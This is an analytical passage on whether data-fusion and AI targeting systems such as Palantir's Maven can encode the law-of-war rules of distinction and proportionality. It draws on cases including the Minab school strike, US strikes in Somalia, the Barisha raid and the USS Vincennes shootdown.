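The Maven Smart System, made by the data analytics company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface. It classifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times reports that the system also uses Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

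No public account shows that Maven chose the school or classified it as military. Former officials told the news site Semafor in March that people were to blame because they had supplied Maven with stale data. Bloomberg later reported that investigators counted over-reliance on artificial intelligence among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. Both accounts can be true, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it doesn't perform.

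According to Bloomberg, some military personnel expected Maven to detect inconsistent or outdated intelligence behind a proposed target. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The first part of the reply is reasonable, since Palantir did not write the entry for the school. The second depends on who had agreed to do what, and the contract terms aren't public. Checking whether a system's own inputs are still good belongs to level 4 of the JDL model, system assessment, and it seems that nobody had clearly assigned this job to either the software or the staff. Bloomberg reports that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and look for information that could disqualify a target, so the check was worth building, though its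 error rate is unknown. Military Times puts Maven's rate of correct object identification at roughly 60 per cent. If the software recognised playgrounds at that rate, it would miss about two in five schools that the database lists as barracks.

An automatically drafted legal justification would not have revealed the error either. If the draft relied on the entry for an IRGC naval facility, it would have described a lawful military objective.

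### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether fused data makes attacks safer or more dangerous on average. In *Maven's dawn*, published by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven reached an air base there in December 2017. Strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79.

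Minimum deaths per strike therefore rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. One or two strikes with high death tolls could account for those 19. The Guardian's investigation of an attack on the Somali town of Jamaame in late 2025, which Al Jazeera relayed in *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, found that 12 civilians were killed.

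The counts are uncertain. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019. The same page gives a minimum of 91 deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, but Shabibi's two figures add up to 104, so Shabibi's analysis seems to count some incidents differently. The Guardian reports that US Africa Command has confirmed only six civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170.

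Shabibi identifies the loosening of the rules for strikes as a confounder. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The Intercept (2020) reported that the White House would neither confirm nor deny this. But according to Informed Comment (2018), the general in charge of US operations in Africa said in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty standard, although he no longer needed White House clearance for each strike. If he did keep it, the change in rules explains the larger number of strikes better than the higher toll per strike.

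The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so a separate count for those months could help distinguish the effect of the rules from that of Maven, though it would cover few strikes. The military also keeps secret which attacks used Maven. The figures support Shabibi's claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, but they do not show that Maven increased it, and more civilians might have died without Maven.

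One attack in Syria shows how better detection can lead to harm. In October 2019 American forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was pointed at the compound. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, which Shabibi cites, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, says he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press, about 300 metres from the raid. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

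If Shabibi's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The error was to treat the people in it as hostile, and it is unclear from his account whether the software suggested that or the commander inferred it. Arkin argues that machines can use more information than soldiers, but in this case the three men would probably not have been attacked without the extra detection.

### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

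The incident that most strongly supports automation is one in which the software had the right information and the crew did not use it. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner since shortly after it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared.

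The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the system's recordings. Several crew members had reported the aircraft descending and gaining speed, but the recordings showed it climbing inside a commercial air corridor, above 12,000 feet when the ship fired. One operator had also linked it to a transponder code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. That signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, as the airliner sent only the kind of code that civil aircraft use.

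The crew had about seven minutes from the airliner's take-off to the decision, and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. Operators also had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Software can do this by subtraction, and it has no expectation of an attack for the numbers to disturb. Using only data that the ship already had, a constraint could have read:

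`refuse if track is climbing, inside a civil corridor, and has sent no military code`

This rule would have blocked the shot without requiring a commander to trust a machine's judgement about intent. The commander would have needed to trust only its record of altitude, position and radio signals, which are among the most reliable data that fusion systems produce.

One complication is the track numbers. The *Vincennes* and another American ship had given the airliner different numbers, and when the system merged the tracks, it kept the other ship's number. It later reused the *Vincennes*'s old number for a distant aircraft that was descending. Some analysts think that crew members who asked about the old number got that aircraft's altitude. If so, part of the crew's misreading came from the way the system labelled its fused tracks.

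An attacker can also satisfy the same rule. A fighter can climb in a civil corridor and send a civil code, because military aircraft carry that equipment too. The *Vincennes* crew knew that in May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, after the *Stark* had held its fire. A constraint that blocks doubtful shots would have saved the airliner, but in other circumstances it could result in the loss of a ship.

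### Which failures a constraint would have caught

These cases contain five types of failure. The table assumes a constraint with only the data available to the people involved at the time.

| Failure | Example | Would a constraint have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stale fact: an entry that was once true | The school listed as part of a naval facility | Only if it checked the entry's age and the date was honest |
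| Unlinked record: the right fact in the wrong system | The analyst's remark of 2019 | No |
| Wrong category: something placed in a class where it doesn't belong | The car at Barisha treated as hostile | No |
| Ignored warning: an alert that people pass over | The alerts on old Iranian entries | Yes, unless a commander could switch it off |
| Human misreading: correct data that people misunderstand | The airliner reported as descending | Yes, if it used the track and not the crew's label |

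A rule that checked only the category would have permitted the strike on the school, because the entry listed the site as a naval facility. The open-world assumption would not have helped, because the entry was wrong rather than missing. The entry would have satisfied even a rule that required proof that the site was unprotected.

An age limit might have worked:

`refuse if last_verified(target) is more than 2 years ago`

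Yet analysts had reviewed the building several times after 2019. If any of these reviews updated the entry's date without checking how the building was used, the limit would have allowed the strike. The entry's date should therefore be the date when somebody last confirmed the site's use.

A constraint connected only to the target database could not have read the analyst's remark. Linking the database to the system that held the remark would have been necessary but perhaps not sufficient, because a program would still have had to turn a written comment about changes at a site into an entry such as "use disputed". A language model could attempt this. Even a crude program that marked every target with an unresolved comment might have sent the school back to an analyst.

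Whether a constraint would have stopped the *Vincennes* from firing depends on which entry it read. The crew had identified the aircraft as an F-14, so a rule that permitted attacks on anything labelled hostile would have permitted this one. The same applies to Arkin's governor. A constraint adds an independent check only when at least one of its inputs does not pass through the person or program whose mistake it is supposed to catch.

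A programmer could turn each existing alert into a refusal, so that commanders couldn't ignore it. But commanders could switch off the refusals for the same reason they passed over the alerts, which two of CNN's sources said was "expediency". Much depends on how long the alerts would have taken to clear. If 400 of 1,000 targets had alerts and an analyst needed two hours to check each against recent images, twenty analysts working ten hours a day would have finished in four days. Commanders could also have attacked the other 600 targets first. The delay would have saved the school only if the analyst who reached its entry had checked the building's present use and then changed the database, which nobody had done in the reviews since 2019.

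## Can the outputs establish who and what may be attacked?

The American target database was wrong about the school at Minab, but its entry at least recorded something legally relevant, whether the building was a military site. Most data fusion outputs instead give positions, object types, standard identities, threat rankings and probabilities of intent. To encode the rule of distinction, a designer has to choose an output to stand for each legal category, and a poor choice will make the constraint wrong even if every entry is correct.

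### "Hostile" and "lawful target"

An operator who labels a pickup hostile is judging which side it belongs to and how dangerous it is. A lawyer deciding whether someone is a lawful target asks about the person's status (member of the enemy's armed forces or civilian) and conduct (fighting, surrendering or treating the wounded). The two judgements usually agree in open battle, where most people on the other side are soldiers who are shooting, but they can easily disagree in a place like the compound.

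The Bayesian network gave a probability of 0.73 that the four men were planning an attack. The law classifies them differently, as the table shows for people who are not surrendering, wounded or medical staff.

| | They plan an attack | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers | Lawful targets | Lawful targets, even if they came to mend a pipe |
| Civilians | Lawful targets only while they take a direct part in the fighting | Protected |

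The score helps to choose between the two columns. The choice between the rows depends on membership of an armed force, and the network has no variable for that. People who shell bases are often fighters, so the score is some evidence of membership, but somebody would have to supply the figures that connect the two. Suppose that 80 per cent of groups planning such an attack belong to the enemy's forces, and 5 per cent of other groups do. The probability that these men are members is then:

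`0.73 × 0.80 + 0.27 × 0.05 = 0.60`

With a threshold of 0.7, a constraint that used the threat score as a measure of membership would permit the attack, and one that used the probability of membership would block it. Both figures also describe the group, so the software gives all four men the same two values.

### A verdict for each category

In the table below, "available" means fusion systems already produce the fact, or something very close to it, with measurable errors. "Inferable with error" means software could estimate the fact from other outputs, though nobody has published how often the estimate would be wrong. "Absent" means no output can represent the category, so a person would have to enter it.

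| Legal category | Nearest fused output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the armed forces | Standard identity; recognition of uniforms and weapons | Inferable with error |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Recorded actions; probability of hostile intent | Inferable with error in open fighting, otherwise absent |
| Person surrendering or wounded | Position and motion | Absent |
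| Medical staff | Recognition of an emblem; group category | Inferable with error if marked, otherwise absent |
| Military objective by nature | Type of object | Available for some types |
| Military objective by location | Position on a map | Absent |
| Military objective by purpose | Plan recognition | Inferable with error |
| Military objective by use | Tracks and actions around the object | Inferable with error |
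| Dual-use object | Tracks of military traffic | Military use inferable with error, civilian use usually absent |
| Object that has lost protection | Recorded attacks from the site | Absent |

### People

Membership of the armed forces is the easiest personal category to establish, because of uniforms. An image classifier could learn to recognise the enemy's camouflage, helmets and rifles, and in a war between two regular armies it might seldom be wrong by day and at close range. But it would miss soldiers in civilian clothes, and it might mistake hunters for soldiers. Against a militia without uniforms, it would have to rely on weapons and behaviour alone. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I also excludes medical personnel and chaplains from combatant status, although they may wear the same uniform as the rest of their unit.

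The ICRC lists status, conduct, intent and causality among the matters that decide whether someone is protected. Of these, sensors record conduct best. If a man fires a mortar from a courtyard, a radar can track the shell back to its launch point while a drone films him beside the tube. If he has just carried a long tube through a gate, the software can only estimate whether it is a weapon and what he intends to do with it.

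A civilian also regains protection from attack when he stops taking part in hostilities. A tracker may follow a man home after he fires a mortar, with the entry "fired at the base" still attached to his track. A constraint that uses `has_participated(p)` instead of `participating(p)` would then permit an attack on him at home.

The output closest to indicating surrender or injury can be misleading. According to the ICRC, wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of pain, or move towards enemy lines to surrender and get treatment. A threat score that rises as people come closer would rise for soldiers approaching to surrender. The ICRC adds that, depending on how an army uses it, a weapon unable to recognise a clear surrender may break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. It considers the danger greatest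 with swarms. Partly for this reason, it wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, repeated the demand in August.

Medical staff are recognisable mainly by their emblem, and an unmarked nurse looks like any other civilian. Weapons are a poor guide to who is a fighter, because Article 13 of the Protocol allows staff of a civilian medical unit to carry light individual weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A rule that counted every armed person as a fighter would permit an attack on a doctor with a pistol.

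### Objects

The ICRC gives examples of military objectives by location (a hill), use (a hotel that temporarily houses troops) and purpose (a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross). A terrain database can show how high the hill is and which roads it overlooks. But the hill matters only if one of the armies needs those roads, which depends on plans that sensors do not record.

Software is better suited to the bridge than to the hotel. If tracks show an armoured column driving towards the only crossing along a 30-kilometre stretch, plan recognition can reasonably predict that the column will use it, though the column may still stop short or turn. The hotel's use has to be inferred from the vehicles outside and the people going in. That inference stops being valid when the troops leave, and the drone may be elsewhere by then. The ICRC therefore rejects sweeping or advance classification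 of such objects, and it considers the cues to enemy intentions too varied for a standard target profile.

The law treats every object that is not a military objective as a civilian object, so "dual-use", a common military label, is not a legal class. A bridge that carries both tanks and bread vans is a military objective as long as it meets both conditions in Article 52(2). Its civilian use then affects how much harm the attack would cause. A record with a single field for use can't include both uses, and an army's database is more likely to include the military one.

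Loss of protection is the hardest category to compute. Under Article 13, a civilian medical unit loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy. Even then the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning must go unheeded. A constraint would need entries such as:

`attack_permitted only if harmful_act(clinic) and warned(clinic) and deadline_passed and not stopped(clinic)`

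A radar might supply part of the first entry by tracking a shell back to the clinic's yard. The second has to come from the attacker's own message log. The Protocol also lists things that do not count as harmful acts, among them armed guards, soldiers being treated there, and weapons that staff have taken from the wounded and not yet handed over. All of these could look like armed men at a clinic in drone footage.

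### Where the type of object is enough

Fused outputs work best against a target such as a missile flying at a warship. Radar measures its speed, height and course directly, and few other objects at sea move in the same way. Nobody uses an anti-ship missile for a civilian purpose, so its type settles its legal status. No one is on board who could surrender. At 300 metres a second it covers 20 kilometres in 67 seconds, which leaves a crew little time to deliberate. A constraint could consist of little more than:

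`permit attack on x only if x is a missile in flight and x is approaching the ship`

The outputs come close to establishing that a military radar or a warship may be attacked. A radar transmits a signal that a receiver can compare with a library of known types, and a warship's hull, engine noise and emissions are hard to hide. The ICRC, which opposes most extensions of autonomous attack, accepts that the status of objects that are military by nature depends less on context and that they are far easier to tell from civilian objects. Its example is a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger. By contrast, a weapon for attacking utility trucks that soldiers have repurposed could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC recommends a treaty that limits autonomous weapons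 to targets that are military by nature.

As with utility trucks, a pickup's type does not determine its legal status. Suppose that one pickup in fifty in the district carries fighters. Software that recognised pickups without a single mistake, and attacked every one, would hit civilians 49 times in 50, and better recognition of the type could not change that figure.

The philosopher Wood (2026) defends autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, arguing that critics misunderstand the principle, define the weapons too broadly and ignore important aspects of how developers and armies are handling them. A weapon's inability to tell a farmer from a fighter hardly matters if an army uses it only against ships in an empty stretch of sea. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* similarly relies on responsible design, control measures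 and experienced operators who know the law. These arguments are convincing as long as armies keep to such targets and places, but the ICRC reports military interest in a broader range of targets and situations.

Even at sea, a target's type does not always establish that it may be attacked. A warship whose crew has surrendered may return the same radar echo as before, and a hospital ship can be as large as a warship. Airport radars transmit, as military radars do. Aircraft are harder to judge by type than missiles. The F-14 that the *Vincennes* crew thought they saw would have been a military objective by nature, but the aircraft was an airliner. The verdict "available" therefore holds only where no civilian object closely resembles the target.

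### Minimally just AI

A designer can avoid most of the missing entries by not trying to determine which attacks are lawful. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose minimally just AI, or MinAI. People choose the target by their usual procedures and send its details to the weapon. The weapon's software then checks the target area for protected symbols, protected sites and signs of surrender, including surrender beacons. If it unexpectedly detects one of these, it follows a failsafe instruction instead of the attack order. It also keeps a log so that people can review what happened.

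Arkin's governor has to find that an attack is permissible, which includes judging proportionality. Galliott and Scholz call this a maximally just design and argue that its more complex reasoning creates more opportunities for fatal errors. Their own design has a small set of hard-coded prohibitions and doesn't assess whether the target is lawful. They see no reason why a weapon with an advanced seeker, the sensor that guides it to its target, could not recognise a red cross and abort. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* makes the same case about the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and argues that spotting a large red cross on a roof or vehicle is not hard.

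Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 planned attacks would mistakenly hit protected sites that bear an emblem and another 10 would hit protected sites without one. If the software behind such a veto notices 8 of the 10 emblems and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other 990 attacks, mistaken strikes fall from 20 to 12, and commanders have to recheck about 20 other attacks. Many would accept those extra checks, although the delay from a false alarm could be dangerous if the target were a mortar about to fire. The calculation also assumes that staff check targets as carefully as before. If they relax because they expect the weapon to catch mistakes, mistaken strikes on unmarked sites could rise from 10 to 15.

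Galliott and Scholz also suggest programming the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites into weapons. Such a list could have saved the school at Minab if its compilers had not relied on the target database. Listing protected sites or detecting protective symbols would not be enough in some of the cases that motivate the proposal. In one, a guided bomb struck a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing, and the train had no protective emblem to detect.

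Adding MinAI to an existing weapon would require a new legal review under Article 36, because it changes how the weapon functions. Galliott and Scholz would like reviewers to adopt MinAI as a recommended standard. They also want countries to share the code and training images, so that poorer states can afford the feature and outsiders can find its weaknesses.

An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz call this perfidy, though Article 37 covers only killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by such a deception. Article 38 also bans improper use of the emblem. They answer that staff can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the weapon reacts only to protected objects it was not expecting. If staff have concluded that the emblem at a site is false, they can tell the weapon to expect it, and the attack proceeds. The same setting would also allow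 an attack on a real hospital that staff had wrongly judged to be fake.

An enemy could also alter a real emblem so that software misses it. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers put markings resembling wear on stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed sign. Another team repeated the test with a detector that first located the sign in the image, and the software recognised every stop sign. That team attributed the first result to images that people had cropped perfectly by hand. Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine a trick that works at every angle, distance and light level, but they call for more research. The experiments are nearly a decade old and used road signs, so they are weak evidence of how well a modern seeker would recognise an emblem on a dusty roof.

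### Signals that machines can read

Some weapon sensors may also fail to detect a painted emblem. Radar does not register colour, and a heat-sensing camera may not show a painted cross that is as warm as the roof around it. By the 1970s the ICRC had concluded that a visual emblem alone could not provide effective protection (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026, *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*). Additional Protocol I defined light and radio signals to complement it, and some medical ships and aircraft use them. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes an emblem that autonomous weapons could recognise with the sensors they most often use.

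Protected parties could also send messages. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes Whiteflag, a protocol with predefined messages that users post to a blockchain, a record shared across many computers. Its protective signs cover hospitals, medical units, humanitarian convoys, cultural property, safety zones and the white flag. A weapon constraint could read such a message as an entry. This would change two of the "absent" verdicts to "available", but only for people able to send a message, which excludes a wounded soldier without a working device.

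The most advanced project of this kind is the Red Cross's digital emblem. The ICRC developed a prototype with ETH Zurich and presented it in Geneva on 9 July 2026. *Red Cross plans digital emblem to protect humanitarian services from cyberattacks* (Taştan Sevinç, 2026), citing Swissinfo, describes the emblem as a cryptographic signature for online infrastructure, a piece of data that software can check for forgery. Military and civilian health services, the ICRC, and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies could use it.

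The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working out how the checking should function. In the draft requirements by Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, an attacker would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The attacker identifies a server or service that it plans to disrupt.
2. Its software looks up the server's domain name and asks whether an emblem belongs to it.
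3. The software checks that the emblem is authentic, that it was issued for this server, and that a competent authority has authorised its use.
4. If everything is in order, the attacker leaves the server alone.

The check for an emblem has to be undetectable. Otherwise, a hospital that noticed the check would know that an attack was coming, and others could display emblems just to get warning of attacks. The owner must also be able to remove the emblem without trace, because displaying it may attract the people it is meant to deter.

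The emblem marks digital services by domain name. At the clinic 60 metres from the compound, it could protect patient records from hackers while the drone overhead received no signal. The IETF working group's charter, *Digital Emblems (diem)*, puts QR codes, Bluetooth and near-field communication (NFC), the short-range radio in payment cards, outside the initial scope. NFC works over only a few centimetres, so an emblem for weapons would need a different kind of transmitter. Fainchtein and colleagues do include places and things among the assets that an emblem could mark, and they leave room for later extensions. One of their proposed uses is in civil aviation, where an emblem would give an aircraft's identity, flight plan and current location and indicate that it carries no military cargo. Such a signal would have given the crew of the *Vincennes* another reason not to fire in 1988.

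The project is still at an early stage. Several national societies have tested the prototype, and in November 2026 the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) announced that a Chinese internet conference had selected it as an outstanding case. The IETF group scheduled its last call for comments on the requirements for November 2025, but the requirements document was still a draft in July 2026, and the architecture and protocol have to come after it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, has a technical report due in January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. States would then still have to write the emblem into IHL.

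### False and missing emblems

A digitally signed emblem is much harder to forge than a painted one. The signature proves who issued the emblem, but not how the vehicle or building carrying it is being used. An ambulance with a valid emblem can carry ammunition. The ICRC wants no central authority, so each state or other party to the conflict would authorise its own medical services. An attacker's software would then have to accept signatures from the enemy's authority, which could issue them dishonestly or have its keys stolen. Fainchtein and colleagues require a way to deal with stolen keys, such as revoking them or making credentials expire quickly.

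Commanders may also ignore an emblem. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* cites attacks in Kunduz in 2015 and al-Atareb, Syria, in 2021 on hospitals whose GPS positions the parties had received. In Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?*, Philippe Stoll, who works on the digital emblem at the ICRC, says the emblem cannot prevent an attack but takes away the excuse of not knowing. Because an attacker can check for the emblem without being detected, investigators could show that a valid emblem was there to find, but outsiders could not show that the attacker had looked. A weapon constraint's own log could show whether it had checked, if the state that owns the weapon released the log.

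A missing emblem is a greater danger to a clinic than a false one. The law protects a clinic because of its medical work, and the emblem only makes that protection visible. Staff may have run out of paint, lost their internet connection or taken the emblem down for fear of attracting fire. A constraint that treated a missing emblem as proof that a site is unprotected would repeat the closed-world assumption and permit attacks on every unmarked clinic.

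## Can the outputs establish whether expected civilian harm is excessive?

Suppose staff have recorded the clinic, and the four men at the compound really are a mortar crew. The crew is then a lawful target, but a strike on it may still be unlawful because of the harm it would do 60 metres away. To apply the proportionality rule, a commander has to estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, then judge whether the harm is excessive relative to the advantage. A weapon constraint that enforced the rule would need both estimates and the judgement. In a fusion system, these would most likely come from JDL level 3, impact assessment.

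### Expected harm

By Steinberg's definition, level 3 covers the effects of one's own strike. In its simplest form, the sum for expected harm would be:

`expected harm = sum over places of (people present at impact × chance that the blast kills or injures each)`

Suppose 20 people will be in the clinic when a small missile hits the compound, and the blast has a 5 per cent chance of killing or injuring each of them. The expected harm is one person killed or injured. An armed force can work out the 5 per cent from weapon tests and the clinic's distance from the blast, but it needs someone who knows the clinic to supply the 20. On a vaccination morning 60 people might be there, which would raise the expected harm from the same strike to three.

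An average also doesn't show how the harm might be distributed. If 20 people in a clinic each face an independent 5 per cent risk of being killed, the average is one death and the chance of five or more deaths is about 0.3 per cent. If there is instead a 5 per cent chance that the missile goes astray and kills all 20, the average is still one death, but the chance of five or more is 5 per cent. Article 51 refers to harm that "may be expected", which is ordinary language and does not specify an average.

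Predicting indirect effects requires different data. The ICRC sets no limit of time or distance on foreseeable indirect effects. If the cable that powers the clinic's refrigerators runs along the compound wall, software can predict that a strike would spoil the vaccines only if it has a map of the local grid.

The data models that armies use to exchange information include little about civilians, as the pickup's record showed. Armed forces estimate collateral damage before strikes, so they must hold some civilian data elsewhere, but outsiders can seldom check how complete it is.

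Misidentifying a target can also distort the harm estimate. The American database listed the school at Minab as part of a naval facility, so an estimate based on that entry would have counted civilians in the surrounding streets but left out everyone in the school, including the children, because it treated them as part of the target.

### Anticipated advantage

Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2020) found in *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* that armed forces have an established method for estimating collateral damage, which intelligence staff apply, but none for estimating military advantage. The study drew on interviews with forty Dutch, German and American commanders. Commanders estimate advantage by their own reasoning, with advice from their teams. One interviewee said the estimate rested on "the feeling of knowing the opponent".

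A designer could try to calculate the advantage from the plan instead:

`advantage = value of the aim × (chance of success with the target destroyed − chance with it intact)`

Suppose a convoy has to leave the base that afternoon, and destroying the mortar with the missile would raise its chance of getting away safely from 0.70 to 0.95. Level 3 software that held the plan could estimate both chances, because both are predictions. The value of the aim is not a prediction, because it depends on how much the commander wants the convoy to get away compared with everything else the unit could do that day.

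The advantage of one strike can also depend on other strikes. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons, which circle until they find a target, attacking radars as part of a larger assault on an enemy's air defences. When assessing each strike, the attacker may consider its contribution to the whole assault. The ICRC adds that an attack "as a whole" must be a finite event with defined limits, and that the advantage of unrelated strikes must be assessed separately.

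A constraint that checks strikes one at a time can miss cumulative harm. If the limit is 0.5 expected civilian casualties per strike, software will approve ten strikes at 0.4 each, for a total of 4 expected casualties. A commander who justifies each strike by the advantage of the whole operation should, for consistency, also count the harm of the whole operation.

### The same footage with four verdicts

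Suppose the expected harm at the clinic in the pickup scene stays at one person and only the advantage changes. If the commander has limited expected civilian casualties to 2 for a great advantage, 0.5 for a moderate one and 0.1 for a slight one, the expected harm is within the limit only when the advantage is great. The drone films the same wall, gate and pickup in all three cases.

| Time | What the commander knows from other sources | Advantage | Limit | Verdict on a harm of 1 |
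|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | 300 soldiers are waiting in the open at the base, within the mortar's range | Great | 2 | Not excessive |
| 14:20 | The soldiers have left, and a few guards remain in shelters | Moderate | 0.5 | Excessive |
| 14:30 | The guards have orders to abandon the base | Slight | 0.1 | Excessive |
| 14:45 | A battalion has orders to pass the compound within the hour | Great | 2 | Not excessive |

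Another commander might set other limits, and a lawyer might dispute any of these verdicts. But as long as advantage counts at all, some level of harm will be excessive at one time and acceptable at another. A program gives the same answer for the same input, so if its only input is the drone's record, it must give the same answer at all four times, which here is wrong at two of them.

Some of the missing information is easy to supply. The attacker's own command system may well record where the 300 soldiers are and when they leave, and software that read those entries could distinguish a strike at 14:05 from one at 14:20. But the weapon would have to keep receiving the entries after launch. Otherwise, a missile launched at 14:05 that arrived at 14:25 would carry out a strike that had become excessive during the flight.

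### Do harm and advantage share a scale?

Critics of automated proportionality argue that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Deaths can at least be counted, but advantage consists of things like ground, time and a weaker enemy. Staff can usually only rank it, for example on the five levels of military necessity in Arkin's prototype. Level 4 in such a ranking is more than level 2, but not necessarily twice as much.

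This matters if a designer divides expected harm by advantage and calls an attack excessive above a set ratio, as one of the designs described earlier does. Suppose the ratio is 0.6 expected casualties per point of advantage. If the five levels of advantage are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the software allows 3 casualties at the top level. If they are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps the same order, it allows 9.6. Lowering the ratio to bring the top level back to 3 would also cut the allowance at the bottom level from 0.6 to about 0.19. The number of civilian casualties the software accepts therefore depends partly on which numbers somebody assigned to the levels.

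The best reply is that commanders make this comparison every day. People often choose between things that can't be measured in the same unit, such as a shorter commute and a larger flat. The rule also doesn't require precise measurement. Maathuis and colleagues note that some military legal advisers interpret "excessive" as "shock to the conscience", "clearly unreasonable", "unreasonable" or "significant imbalance". Most people could recognise that destroying an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry is excessive without assigning numbers to the civilian harm or the military advantage.

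The reply is right that people can make the comparison, but it does not show that they agree on the answer. The advisers' phrases imply different limits, since an attack can be unreasonable without shocking anyone. The law can allow different commanders to reach different reasonable answers, but a program has to apply one of them.

Software can apply a commander's judgements to new cases without putting harm and advantage on a common scale, if it only compares harm with harm and advantage with advantage. Suppose the commander has decided that one expected casualty is excessive when the mortar threatens only a few guards in shelters. Then two expected casualties for the same advantage are also excessive, and so is one when the base is empty. These comparisons can't settle a new case with both more harm and more advantage, so the software should pass it to a person.

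### A fuzzy model for cyber targeting

Maathuis and colleagues built a model that attempts all three parts of the rule for cyberattacks. Given a proposed target and cyber weapon, it advises the commander whether the attack is "disproportional". They based it on their interviews, two military exercises and case studies of five real operations, including Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The model has three layers:

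1. The effects layer has eleven inputs, among them the aim of the attack, the target's defences, its connections to civilian systems and the type of cyber weapon. From these it estimates what the attack would do to the target and to others, and how probably.
2. The classification layer sorts the effects into military advantage, collateral damage and military disadvantage, which means unintended harm to one's own side, allies, neutrals or the target itself. It grades each from "no" to "very high".
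3. The decision layer compares advantage with collateral damage and takes into account whether each concerns people or objects.

The model works with fuzzy rules. Collateral damage is a number from 0 to 1. "Low" damage is fully true at 0.31 and fades to false at 0.19 and 0.43, while "medium" damage is fully true at 0.49 and fades to false at 0.37 and 0.61. A value of 0.40 is therefore "low" to a degree of 0.25 and also "medium" to a degree of 0.25. The software applies every rule that is at least partly true and averages the results, giving more weight to the rules that fit better. One of its rules, slightly shortened, is:

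`if advantage is low and collateral damage is high, and both concern objects, then disproportional`

Such a rule is easy to read, but its designers chose the common scale. They gave advantage and damage the same categories over the same range of numbers, so "high" harm matches "high" advantage by definition. Whoever decides what counts as high still has to make the difficult comparison.

The inputs also leave out much of what is legally relevant. None of them is a count of people, and a single category covers everything from mental injury to death. In the model, advantage means intended effects that contribute to the military objective, and the possible objectives are to manipulate, capture, neutralise or destroy. This measures how well the attack would work but not how much its success would matter that day, so no input would change if the soldiers left the base between 14:05 and 14:20.

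### How experts checked the model

In April 2019, four military-technical experts, each with more than 15 years' experience, spent a day on two invented cases. In one, terrorists plan to fly a drone carrying 3 kilograms of explosives at a president giving a speech in a city centre, and the proposed malware would make the drone fly at random. In the other, terrorists with a cargo ship carrying chemical agents need to refuel it at a civilian port, and the proposed cyberattack would shut down the port's pump station.

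| Case | Experts who found the attack proportional | Experts who found it disproportional | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1 | 3 | Disproportional |
| Cargo ship | 4 | 0 | Proportional |

Maathuis and colleagues report an accuracy of 75 per cent for the drone and 100 per cent for the ship. These figures measure agreement with the four experts, because there was no independent correct answer to compare with. Random guessing on the two yes-or-no verdicts would match the majority both times in one trial out of four. The same experts supplied the input values, so the test did not show whether a machine could establish the facts itself. Three of the experts rated the model useful, and the fourth was neutral.

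The experts also suggested cancelling or moving the speech, or taking full control of the drone and landing it somewhere safe. The model could not have proposed these alternatives, because it can only assess the combination of target and weapon that somebody gives it.

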